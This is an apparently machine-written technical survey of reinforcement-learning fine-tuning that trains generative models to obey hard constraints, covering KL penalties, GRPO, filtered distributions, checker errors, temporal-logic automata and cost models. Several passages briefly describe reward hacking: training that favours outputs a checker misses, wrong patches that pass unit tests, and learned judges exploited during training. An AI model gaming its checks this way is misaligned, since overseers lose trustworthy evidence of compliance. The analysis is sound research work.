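# Training generative models by reinforcement learning to obey hard constraints: methods, guarantees and failures

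## Hard constraints and reinforcement learning fine-tuning

A generative model is a program that produces text, computer code, molecules, driving manoeuvres or other outputs by drawing them at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Many uses of these models come with hard constraints, which are rules that no output may break. For example, a data file must parse, an atom must not form more bonds than chemistry allows, and a car must give way to a pedestrian on a crossing. A pretrained model usually breaks such rules some of the time, because it has learned to produce outputs that resemble its examples, and these can still break a rule. One remedy is to train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on whether an output obeys the rules,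 the model can learn to obey them without an external filter to catch its mistakes.

Let a(y) be the probability that the pretrained model, or base model, generates the output y. A language model generates y one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so a(y) is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. With a prompt x, the distribution becomes a(y|x). A hard constraint is a function b that returns 1 for a permitted output and 0 for any other. The checker is the program, automaton or learned classifier that computes b.

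For text, b can be as simple as a search for a word. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, required a passage of 30 tokens to contain the string "amazing". For code and structured data, b can test whether the output parses. *Logos* (2026), a model for molecular design, was trained partly with a reward for answers in valid JSON. Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters in SMILES notation. *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025) gives a string 1 if standard chemistry software can read it and every atom has the right number of bonds, and 0 otherwise. For driving, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code into logical checks.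 One check fails whenever the car does not start to slow for a pedestrian who has priority.

A model's acceptance rate is the share of its outputs that pass the checker, and its violation rate is the share that fail. Both depend on the prompts and the sampling method. A model can have a tiny acceptance rate even for a rule that is easy to state. For example, Kim and colleagues' base model wrote "amazing" in about 0.23% of its passages.

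### Three promises that sound alike

A developer who reports that a model "satisfies a safety constraint" may be promising any of the following:

- Every output complies. Whatever the prompt, the model has no chance of producing an output with b = 0.
- The violation rate is below a stated level, say 5%, for each prompt taken separately.
- The average cost is below a limit. Each output has a cost that measures how badly it breaks the rule, and the limit applies to the mean over all prompts and outputs.

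These are only the main families. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, from limits on expected total cost to conditions that must hold with probability one at every step.

A constraint on average cost is much weaker than it sounds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-prompt example. A cost model, a learned scorer, gives unsafe outputs a positive cost and safe ones a cost of zero or less. The output of the model under test has a cost of −10 for prompt A and 5 for prompt B.

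| Promise | What the model does | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Every output complies | The output for prompt B is unsafe | No |
| Violation rate below 5% for each prompt | 0% on prompt A, 100% on prompt B | No |
| Average cost at most 0 | The mean of −10 and 5 is −2.5 | Yes |

Peng and colleagues named the effect "safety compensation", in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. They observed it in a language model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training against the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the model already satisfied that constraint.

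The negative costs are part of the problem. If costs can't be negative, a limit on the mean also limits how often large costs occur. By Markov's inequality, if the mean is at most μ, at most a share μ/τ of outputs can have a cost above τ. But this bound can be high, and Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the true share can come arbitrarily close to it. With a mean limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, almost a fifth of outputs could exceed the threshold.

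A cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise does better, because its mean is the overall violation rate. But that rate is still an average over prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the driving model of Dagda and colleagues passed 92.9% of its rule checks, but none in the scenarios with pedestrians and children, where the rule required it to give way.

Constraints on average cost are popular because a mean cost has the same mathematical form as a mean reward, so the same algorithms can handle both. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method for making chat models harmless, starts by requiring every response to be safe, then replaces this requirement with a limit on expected cost, arguing that a guarantee for all possible responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". Despite its title, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states that its objective enforces safety in expectation and not for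 each sample. Including a limit in the training objective also does not ensure that the trained model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee even for its average cost.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model. This copy, the policy π, is what training changes. Each round has the same steps:

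1. Take a batch of prompts and sample one or more outputs for each from the current policy.
2. Run the checker on every output and turn the result into a reward r(x, y), often together with a score for quality.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters so that outputs with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the others less so.
4. In the same adjustment, charge the policy for moving away from the base model.

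Over many rounds the policy climbs towards a maximum of

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ a),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own outputs. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ a), is the average of log(π(y|x) / a(y|x)) over those same outputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and it grows as the policy concentrates on things the base model would rarely have produced. The weight β sets the price. Without this KL penalty, a policy with a pure compliance reward could settle on a single permitted output and repeat it forever, with a perfect score.

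Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward r from a model of human preferences, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets it from a program or another automatic test. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write both as one objective, the expected reward on each input. Under this objective, a violation is only a low score, which high enough rewards on other outputs can offset.

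Ordinary training by gradient descent requires b to change smoothly with the model's parameters, but b jumps from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the gradient of the output's probability, so the checker can remain a black box. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family, computes the gradient of log π(y|x) for each sampled output, multiplies it by the reward minus a baseline, and takes a step along the average. The baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, reduces noise without changing the direction of the step on average.

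Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch. It divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that drew the sample, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Pushing the probability beyond the band in the favoured direction therefore doesn't improve the objective. The baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward from a partial output. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks of the value model: it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. When a rule applies to the finished output, the reward for obeying it arrives only at the last token.

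*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. For each prompt it draws a group of outputs, 64 in the original experiments, and uses the group's own mean as the baseline. The advantage of output i, which determines how hard the update pushes on it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

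Suppose eight outputs answer the same prompt and six of them comply, with a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each complying output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each violation gets −1.73. If all eight comply, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the outputs were wrong. GRPO therefore gets little signal for teaching a yes-or-no rule that the base model almost never satisfies, or for removing the last violations of a rule that it almost always satisfies. At one violation per thousand outputs, about 99% of groups of eight contain no violation.

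In the driving study, Dagda and colleagues sampled four candidate control actions for each camera image, projected the car's motion a short way ahead under each, and rewarded the candidates that passed the Highway Code checks. Their best variant of GRPO raised the overall pass rate on about 3,600 held-out simulated images from 92.9% to 97.6% and removed every observed failure to give way. Keeping a safe distance from the car in front proved much harder. Pass rates for that check started at 75–87% and rose by only about two to four percentage points.

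That variant leaves out the KL penalty and relies on a separate penalty for departing from an expert driver's actions. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) also omits the KL penalty, for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains without it too. Clipping still limits each step in these methods, but it does not limit how far the policy can move in total.

### From melodies to chat models

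The idea of tuning a pretrained generator on explicit rules, with a KL penalty to preserve what it learned in pretraining, is about ten years old. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook. The paper used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next note, whereas later work mostly adjusts the policy directly. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs, which carried a penalty of −100, fell from 63.3% to almost zero. But in the variant that eliminated repetition, compliance with the rule that each melody should have a single highest note, which carried a reward of only 3, fell from 64.7% to 56.4%. On molecules, the same approach raised the share of valid strings from 30.3% to only 35.8%.

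Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, credit this work and a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues with the KL-penalised fine-tuning later used in RLHF for chat models. In 2023, Safe RLHF added a separate cost function for harmlessness and a limit on that cost. Since 2024, GRPO has reduced the computing resources needed to train against automatic checkers.

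### The filtered distribution

Compliance alone is a poor goal, because a model that always prints the same permitted sentence achieves it. The natural target is a model that always complies and otherwise changes as little as possible. To construct it, delete every forbidden output from the base model's distribution and rescale what remains:

g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z, with Z = the sum of a(y) · b(y) over all outputs y.

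This is the filtered distribution. Z is the base model's acceptance rate, and g is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being permitted. If one permitted output is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is also twice as likely under g.

Khalifa and colleagues show that g is the unique closest distribution to the base model among all those that always comply, with KL divergence as the measure. The argument is short. Let p be any distribution that gives probability only to permitted outputs. On those outputs a(y) = Z · g(y), and substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

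KL(p ‖ a) = KL(p ‖ g) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals g. So g is the best choice, and −log Z is the smallest divergence from the base model that full compliance allows. With natural logarithms, this minimum is about 0.1 for a base model that already complies 90% of the time, and about 6.1 for the "amazing" rule.

Kim and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a model generating token by token cannot in general match the filtered distribution. The distribution therefore serves more as a standard for comparison than as a goal that training can reach.

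### Why train the rule into the model

Compliance can also come from methods applied at inference time, without further training. Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Rejection sampling draws complete outputs until one passes the checker. Repair edits a failed output, for instance by adding a missing bracket. Decoding methods such as the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keep the base model frozen and balance reward against constraint violation during generation.

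Masking guarantees compliance with a rule such as "never write the word *bad*", but Kim and colleagues note that the resulting distribution differs from g, the model's original distribution conditioned on obeying the rule. Suppose a model writes two words, and the first is "not" or "very" with equal probability. After "not", it writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%; after "very", these percentages are reversed. Filtering out every phrase with "bad" gives g, in which "very good" has a probability of 90% and "not good" 10%. Masking makes the two phrases equally likely, because it changes only the second word, after the model has already chosen "not" half the time.

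Masking also requires knowing, partway through the output, which tokens lead to a violation, but many rules can be checked only once the output is complete. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues asked for stories that open unhappily and end with a highly positive sentence, which no checker can judge until the model has written it.

Rejection sampling can enforce such rules, and when it draws from the base model, the accepted passages follow g exactly. But it takes 435 draws on average to get one accepted passage under the "amazing" rule, and about 200 for the happy ending. Sampling from a model that has learned the rule takes far fewer.

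The remaining reason applies to models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the mask, the checker or the repair step, which leaves only the behaviour trained into the weights. But Entesari and Fazlyab note that further fine-tuning can damage a model's safety behaviour even when the new training data are harmless.

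## Writing the constraint as a test

Training can enforce only what the checker detects, so the choice of checker limits everything that follows. The formulas above treat the checker's verdict as the rule b itself, but in practice the two can disagree. A missed violation is an output that breaks the rule and still passes the checker. A false alarm is a permitted output that fails. (Most papers call a missed violation a "false positive", because the checker's verdict was positive.)

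Suppose 10% of the base model's outputs break the rule and the checker misses 2% of those. Of 100,000 outputs, 10,000 are bad, and the checker passes 200 of these and all 90,000 good ones. So 200 of the 90,200 outputs that pass, or about 0.22%, are bad. A policy that exactly matched this filtered distribution would have a violation rate of zero as measured by the checker and a true rate of about 0.22%.

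More generally, let p be the share of base outputs that are bad, m the share of bad outputs that the checker misses, and f the share of good outputs that it rejects. The share of bad outputs among those that pass is

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f)).

The same miss rate leaves a far higher share of bad outputs among those that pass when the base model rarely obeys the rule. If 99% of base outputs are bad and the checker misses 2% of them, about 66% of the outputs that pass are bad. False alarms also raise this share, because they remove good outputs from the pool. In the first example, rejecting half of the good outputs would double the share to 0.44%.

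These figures assume that the miss rate stays fixed, but reward training can make the missed cases more common, and checkers can catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, a checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

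### Programs

A program can test any property computable from the finished output. It can search for a word, parse a data file, compile code and run it against tests, or simulate a manoeuvre. It needs no training data and usually gives the same result every time for the same output. Most of its errors occur because the property it computes differs from the rule its author intended.

A test can exactly match the constraint "the passage must contain the string *amazing*", but a test for "the output must be a correct call to the calendar tool" can differ from the constraint in many ways. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measured the effect of removing these differences one at a time, using 500 faulty tool calls as test cases. A tool call is a short JSON message that requests an action from another program, such as scheduling an event.

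| Checks in force | Faulty calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| … and the tool name is right | 374 |
| … and the argument values are right | 187 |
| … and there are no extra fields | 124 |
| … and no field appears twice | 62 |
| … and the output is a JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

Ray designed the faulty calls to trigger these bugs, so the counts show how much a plausible-looking checker can let through, but not how often a real model would make such mistakes. Ray also ran an existing validator, jsonschema, on 80 faulty calls. It accepted none, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the result is not evidence that it can recognise a wrong value.

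A program that tests a constraint can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, which error it makes depends on what the program tests and who wrote it. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7–14% of correct ones, often because of notation. For example, a checker that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, tend to accept wrong code instead. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

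With a simulator, a program can also check physical consequences, but the check depends on a model of the world. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, computed the probability that an agent's next action would lead to an unsafe state. They point out that such results are only as valid as the model behind them. A short projection, like the one in Dagda and colleagues' driving checks, also can't detect a conflict that develops later.

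### Automata for rules about order

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid a software agent from sending an email outside the company after it has opened a confidential file. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("now and at every later step") and U ("until"). The original logic describes runs that never end, so LTLf, a variant for finite sequences, is better suited to finite outputs.

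*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) used LTLf rules to train sequence models on navigation tasks. The method relies on the standard result that every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a fixed list of states, a table that gives the next state for each event, and a set of accepting states. An output complies if the automaton is in an accepting state when the output ends.

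Let A be "opens a confidential file" and B "sends an email outside the company", with one event per step. The rule "never B after A" is G(A → ¬X F B) in LTLf, and three states are enough to check it:

| State | Next state on A | Next state on B | Next state on anything else | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no A so far | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1: A has happened | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2: B has followed A | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

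The machine starts in state 0. The sequence B, A, other takes it through states 0, 1 and 1, and it accepts. The sequence A, other, B takes it through states 1, 1 and 2, and it rejects. The machine cannot leave state 2, so the checker can report the violation as soon as it happens. A violation of a rule such as "A must happen at some point" can't be confirmed until the output ends, so Ansarifard and colleagues judge only complete sequences and treat any sequence without an end marker as a failure. An output cut off by a length limit therefore counts as a violation of "never B after A" even if it contains neither event.

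A finite automaton can't count without limit, so it can't check that brackets match at every depth of nesting, though a parser can. When an automaton can express the rule, it applies the formula exactly, so errors come from the formula or from the labels. For example, writing the rule above as G(A → X G ¬B) wrongly rejects every sequence that ends with A, because X in LTLf requires a next step to exist. Labels vary in how hard they are to assign. A program can recognise "opens a confidential file" from an activity log, but recognising "gives a medical diagnosis" in a conversation takes a learned classifier, and its mistakes can make the automaton's result wrong.

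### Temporal rules and rewards

To train a model on a temporal rule, developers must turn the rule into a reward. Jansen and colleagues state that designing rewards is not, in general, sufficient to capture temporal logic constraints. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes problems with the natural approach of deriving the reward directly from an automaton's acceptance condition. How far the limitation extends depends on how the rewards from different steps are combined.

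The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward works in general, even for the simple rule "eventually reach the goal", and they note that the proof adapts to "always stay safe". For any reward fixed in advance, even one that depends on the whole history, there is an environment where the policy with the highest discounted reward is not the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

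An example with a safety rule shows why. Option 1 has a 1% risk of breaking the rule immediately and no risk afterwards. Option 2 has a one-in-a-million risk at every step, with no end to the steps. Option 1 therefore has a 99% chance of never breaking the rule, while option 2 is certain to break it eventually. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the first violation, the expected penalty is 0.01 for option 1 and about 0.0001 for option 2, so training would choose option 2. A γ closer to 1 would fix this case, but the problem would return if the risk per step were small enough.

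Averaging the reward over an endless run works better than discounting it. Alur and colleagues show that an average reward can express both "reach the goal" and "always stay safe". It still fails for some rules if the reward has no memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit has no effect on an infinite average, so a car that never stops there gets the same average reward as one that obeys. The same paper proves that averaging works for every LTL rule if the reward has a finite memory, which in this example is a count of visits. The claim that rewards can't capture temporal logic therefore holds for the discounted rewards in most common use, but not for all rewards.

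Being able to express a rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn to obey it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that, in an unknown environment, a finite number of trials can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability exactly when some fixed number of steps always settles whether the rule holds. Otherwise, the event that determines whether the rule holds can be too rare to show up in the trials. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance at each step will occur within 100,000 steps less than 10% of the time.

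Most generative models avoid much of this difficulty because their outputs have a maximum length, so every rule about an output is settled by the last token. Training can run the automaton to the end and give a single undiscounted reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The expected reward then equals the probability of compliance, and the rule doesn't have to be translated into step-by-step rewards. A model that only writes text also has no unknown environment to explore, since its next state is the text so far plus the token it has sampled.

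A checker for bounded outputs covers only what happens within them, so an agent that passes the test on every 200-step episode may still break the rule at step 201. A rule about proportions over many outputs needs a different method because it is not a property of any single output.

### Learned classifiers and cost models

A conventional program cannot check a rule about meaning, such as a ban on answers that would help someone commit a crime. Developers instead train a model on human judgments or prompt a language model to act as a judge. These checkers can handle almost any rule people can describe, but they misjudge some outputs, and their errors are harder to predict than a parser's.

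A cost model's errors depend partly on its training data. Annotators often compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into costs by setting the probability that answer 2 looks more harmful than answer 1 to σ(C₂ − C₁), where C is an answer's cost and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the cost of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. To set that boundary at zero, Safe RLHF adds a second term to the cost model's training loss, based on a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer.

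*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. Take two safe answers, of which annotators always rate answer 2 as slightly more harmful. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on C₂ is

−N · log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K · log σ(−C₂).

The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it below zero. They balance where σ(C₂) · (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)) = N/K. If C₁ is −0.9 and N/K is about 2, C₂ settles at about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side. K answers form N = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so N/K is (K − 1)/2. With five answers, this ratio reaches 2 and the best-fitting cost model scores a safe answer as unsafe.

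This simplified example assumes that every comparison pushes on the same score and that C₁ stays fixed at −0.9. If training could also lower C₁, it could satisfy all the comparisons and labels by spreading the safe answers out below zero. The example therefore shows a conflict between the two terms, but it does not show that the error is inevitable.

The paper's tests of Safe RLHF's actual cost model are stronger evidence. Words associated with harm appear to influence its scores. It rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and another that refused a request and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, it scored 0.07 out of 1 on one model's responses and 0.32 on another's.

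The replacement in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is a language model fine-tuned on 2,500 prompt–answer pairs, each with an absolute label of safe or unsafe. It scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the same XSTest responses, and the paper reports about 92% agreement with human judgments on its own test prompts. That 92% is the share of answers that the classifier called safe and human experts confirmed. The experiment used 1,000 prompts and two policies, one trained with each method:

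| Policy that wrote the answers | Cost model | Called safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | Original | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Replacement | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Original | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The original cost model's "safe" labels were thus about as reliable as the replacement's. The original's main fault was rejecting answers that experts considered safe, including at least 628 from the Safe RLHF policy. The replacement avoided most of these errors but accepted more unsafe answers. The same policy gave 286 unsafe answers, and the replacement rejected only 214 answers in total, so it missed at least 72 unsafe ones, a quarter of the total. For the other policy, it missed at least 35%. A policy whose answers the replacement always classified as safe could still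 give an unsafe answer 6–9% of the time, and more often if training favoured the cases that the replacement misses.

Language models acting as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on mathematics problems in which a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. By contrast, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found model-based checkers more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers, though easier to exploit during training.

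### Combining code and judges

Many instructions combine rules that code can check with rules that need judgement, such as "write under 100 words, in a friendly tone". *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else, such as style and content. In a preliminary test, each method had to pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke a rule that code can check, code was correct in 60.6% of cases and the language model in 31.5%. When it broke a rule about style or content, code was correct in 13.2% and the language model in 48.1%.

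The researchers then trained a model with GRPO on about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 rules each, and repeated the training with parts of the checker removed. They measured the results on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, and CFBench, which covers a wider range of rules:

| Checker used in training | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 63.0 |
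| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all rules | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge for style and content only, no code | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code only, no judge | 74.7 | 59.0 |

On IFEval, removing either part lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. A judge that checked every rule did better than one that left length, format and keywords unchecked, so even an unreliable check of those rules helped. About 78% of the rules in the training data needed a judge. Training on code checks alone therefore left most rules unchecked, and the model scored four points lower on CFBench than before training.

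Peng, Qi and colleagues set the reward to the average of the code score and the judge's score, each 0 or 1. An output that broke a length limit but scored 1 from the judge therefore still received a reward of 0.5. Their method also allows multiplying the two scores, which would reward only outputs that pass both checks, as a hard constraint requires.

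## Rewarding compliance with a fixed penalty

The simplest way to train against a checker is to put a price on failing it. Each output earns a task reward r(x, y), such as a score for quality, and loses a fixed amount λ if the checker rejects it. With the KL penalty included, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − λ · v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ a),

where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation amounts to λ = 1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

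### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, let R(y) = r(y) − λ · v(y) be the total reward of output y. The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = a(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / W,

where W rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove this in a few lines. Substituting the formula for π* into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

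KL(π ‖ π*) = log W − (1/β) · ( E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ a) ).

The expression in the large brackets is the training objective. Since log W does not depend on π, raising the objective reduces the divergence from π*, which is zero only when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

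The violation rate follows from adding up π* over the forbidden outputs and over the permitted ones. If all outputs earn the same task reward, so that violating brings no other gain, the terms in r cancel and

odds of violation after training = odds before training × exp(−λ/β).

The odds are the violation rate divided by the acceptance rate, so a rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With λ = 1, the formula gives these rates:

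| β | Odds multiplied by | Violation rate, from 10% | Violation rate, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.9% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.5% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0005% | 0.45% |

Only the ratio λ/β matters here, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving β. Because the factor is the same for every prompt, a setting that looks adequate for a typical prompt can leave a very high violation rate on prompts where the base model almost always breaks the rule, as the row for β = 0.5 shows.

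No finite λ brings the violation rate to zero, because π* gives some probability to every output the base model can produce. Permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so π* approaches the filtered distribution as λ/β grows.

### When breaking the rule pays

Violations often earn extra task reward. A full answer to a dangerous question, for example, may score higher for helpfulness than a refusal. Suppose every violating output earns 0.8 more task reward than every permitted one. With λ = 1, the net penalty is only 0.2. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−2) instead of exp(−10), so the violation rate is about 1.5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than without the gain. A gain of 1 would cancel the penalty and leave the rate at 10%, and a gain of 1.2 would raise it to 45%.

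Even a few high-scoring violations can raise the violation rate substantially, because the exponential gives the most weight to the largest rewards. If only 1% of the violating outputs earned the extra 0.8, the violation rate at β = 0.1 would be about 30 times higher than if none did.

For a uniform gain G, rearranging the formula gives the penalty needed for a target rate:

λ = G + β · log(base odds / target odds).

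Reducing a 10% violation rate to one in a million at β = 0.1 requires a λ of about 1.16 if violations bring no gain in reward, and 1.96 if the gain G is 0.8. Developers seldom know G in advance, which is one reason to use penalties that adjust themselves during training. Lowering β can't make up for a λ that is too small. A smaller β makes the model follow the penalized reward more closely, which raises the violation rate when the gain exceeds the penalty.

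### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so a penalty that is fixed in the reward varies in the update. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, leaving out GRPO's clipping. Let p be the success rate after the previous round and s = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the reward. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the optimum for the next round has

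odds of failure = base odds × exp(−1/(β · s)).

The effective penalty is therefore 1/s, which is 2 when half of the outputs fail, 3.3 when 10% fail and 10 when 1% fail. In principle, GRPO penalizes each violation more heavily as violations become rarer, but rare violations also appear in fewer groups, which slows learning.

Actual training can fall far short of this optimum. Mroueh trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems at β = 0.1. Since s is at most 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of failure by at most exp(−20), about two billionths. A model at the optimum would therefore almost always solve any problem that the base model solved even once in a thousand attempts. On 1,319 test problems, however, the average success rate rose only from 21% to 37.5%. Some of the gap comes from problems that the base model never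 solved, where training changed little. The rest comes from limited training, sampling noise and testing on problems not used in training.

### Partial credit

A prompt often contains several constraints. A model that meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, independently, meets all five 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A developer can reward the fraction of constraints met (partial credit), or give a reward of 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise.

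At the optimum, partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward differ mostly in scale. With five constraints, breaking one lowers the reward by 0.2 under partial credit and by 1 under the all-or-nothing reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for partial credit would break at least one constraint in 3.5% of outputs, compared with 0.0013% for the all-or-nothing reward. Multiplying the partial reward by five would remove nearly all of this difference.

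*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes the all-or-nothing reward as sparse and the fraction of constraints met as ambiguous. A model that never meets all the constraints gets no signal from the all-or-nothing reward, while a fractional score of 0.8 doesn't identify the constraint that failed. The paper proposes deleting the unmet constraints from the prompt of a failed response, then training on the pair as a success.

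Partial credit can also keep a model producing responses that meet only some of the constraints. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which the push on an output is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose a response that meets one of two constraints has probability 0.6, a response that meets both has probability 0.01, and all others meet neither. With a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met, the average reward is 0.31. The push is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 on the half-correct response and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 on the correct one, so training mainly raises the probability of the half-correct response. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, and the push is −0.006 on the half-correct response and +0.010 on the correct one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near mediocre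 outputs for an arbitrarily long time.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained the same two constraints. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from partial credit, while it could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. But in some runs with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. They also cite earlier work on models that almost never produced a fully correct output, where starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

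A larger experiment favours the strict reward. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on instructions with lists of criteria, which a second language model checked one by one. The score is the percentage of responses that meet every criterion:

| Reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.4 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 53.6 |
| Average of the fraction and the all-or-nothing reward | 55.7 |
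| All-or-nothing | 58.1 |

The model already met every criterion about half the time, so the strict reward had many successes to reinforce. The score also measures exactly what that reward trains for, which is the right measure for hard constraints.

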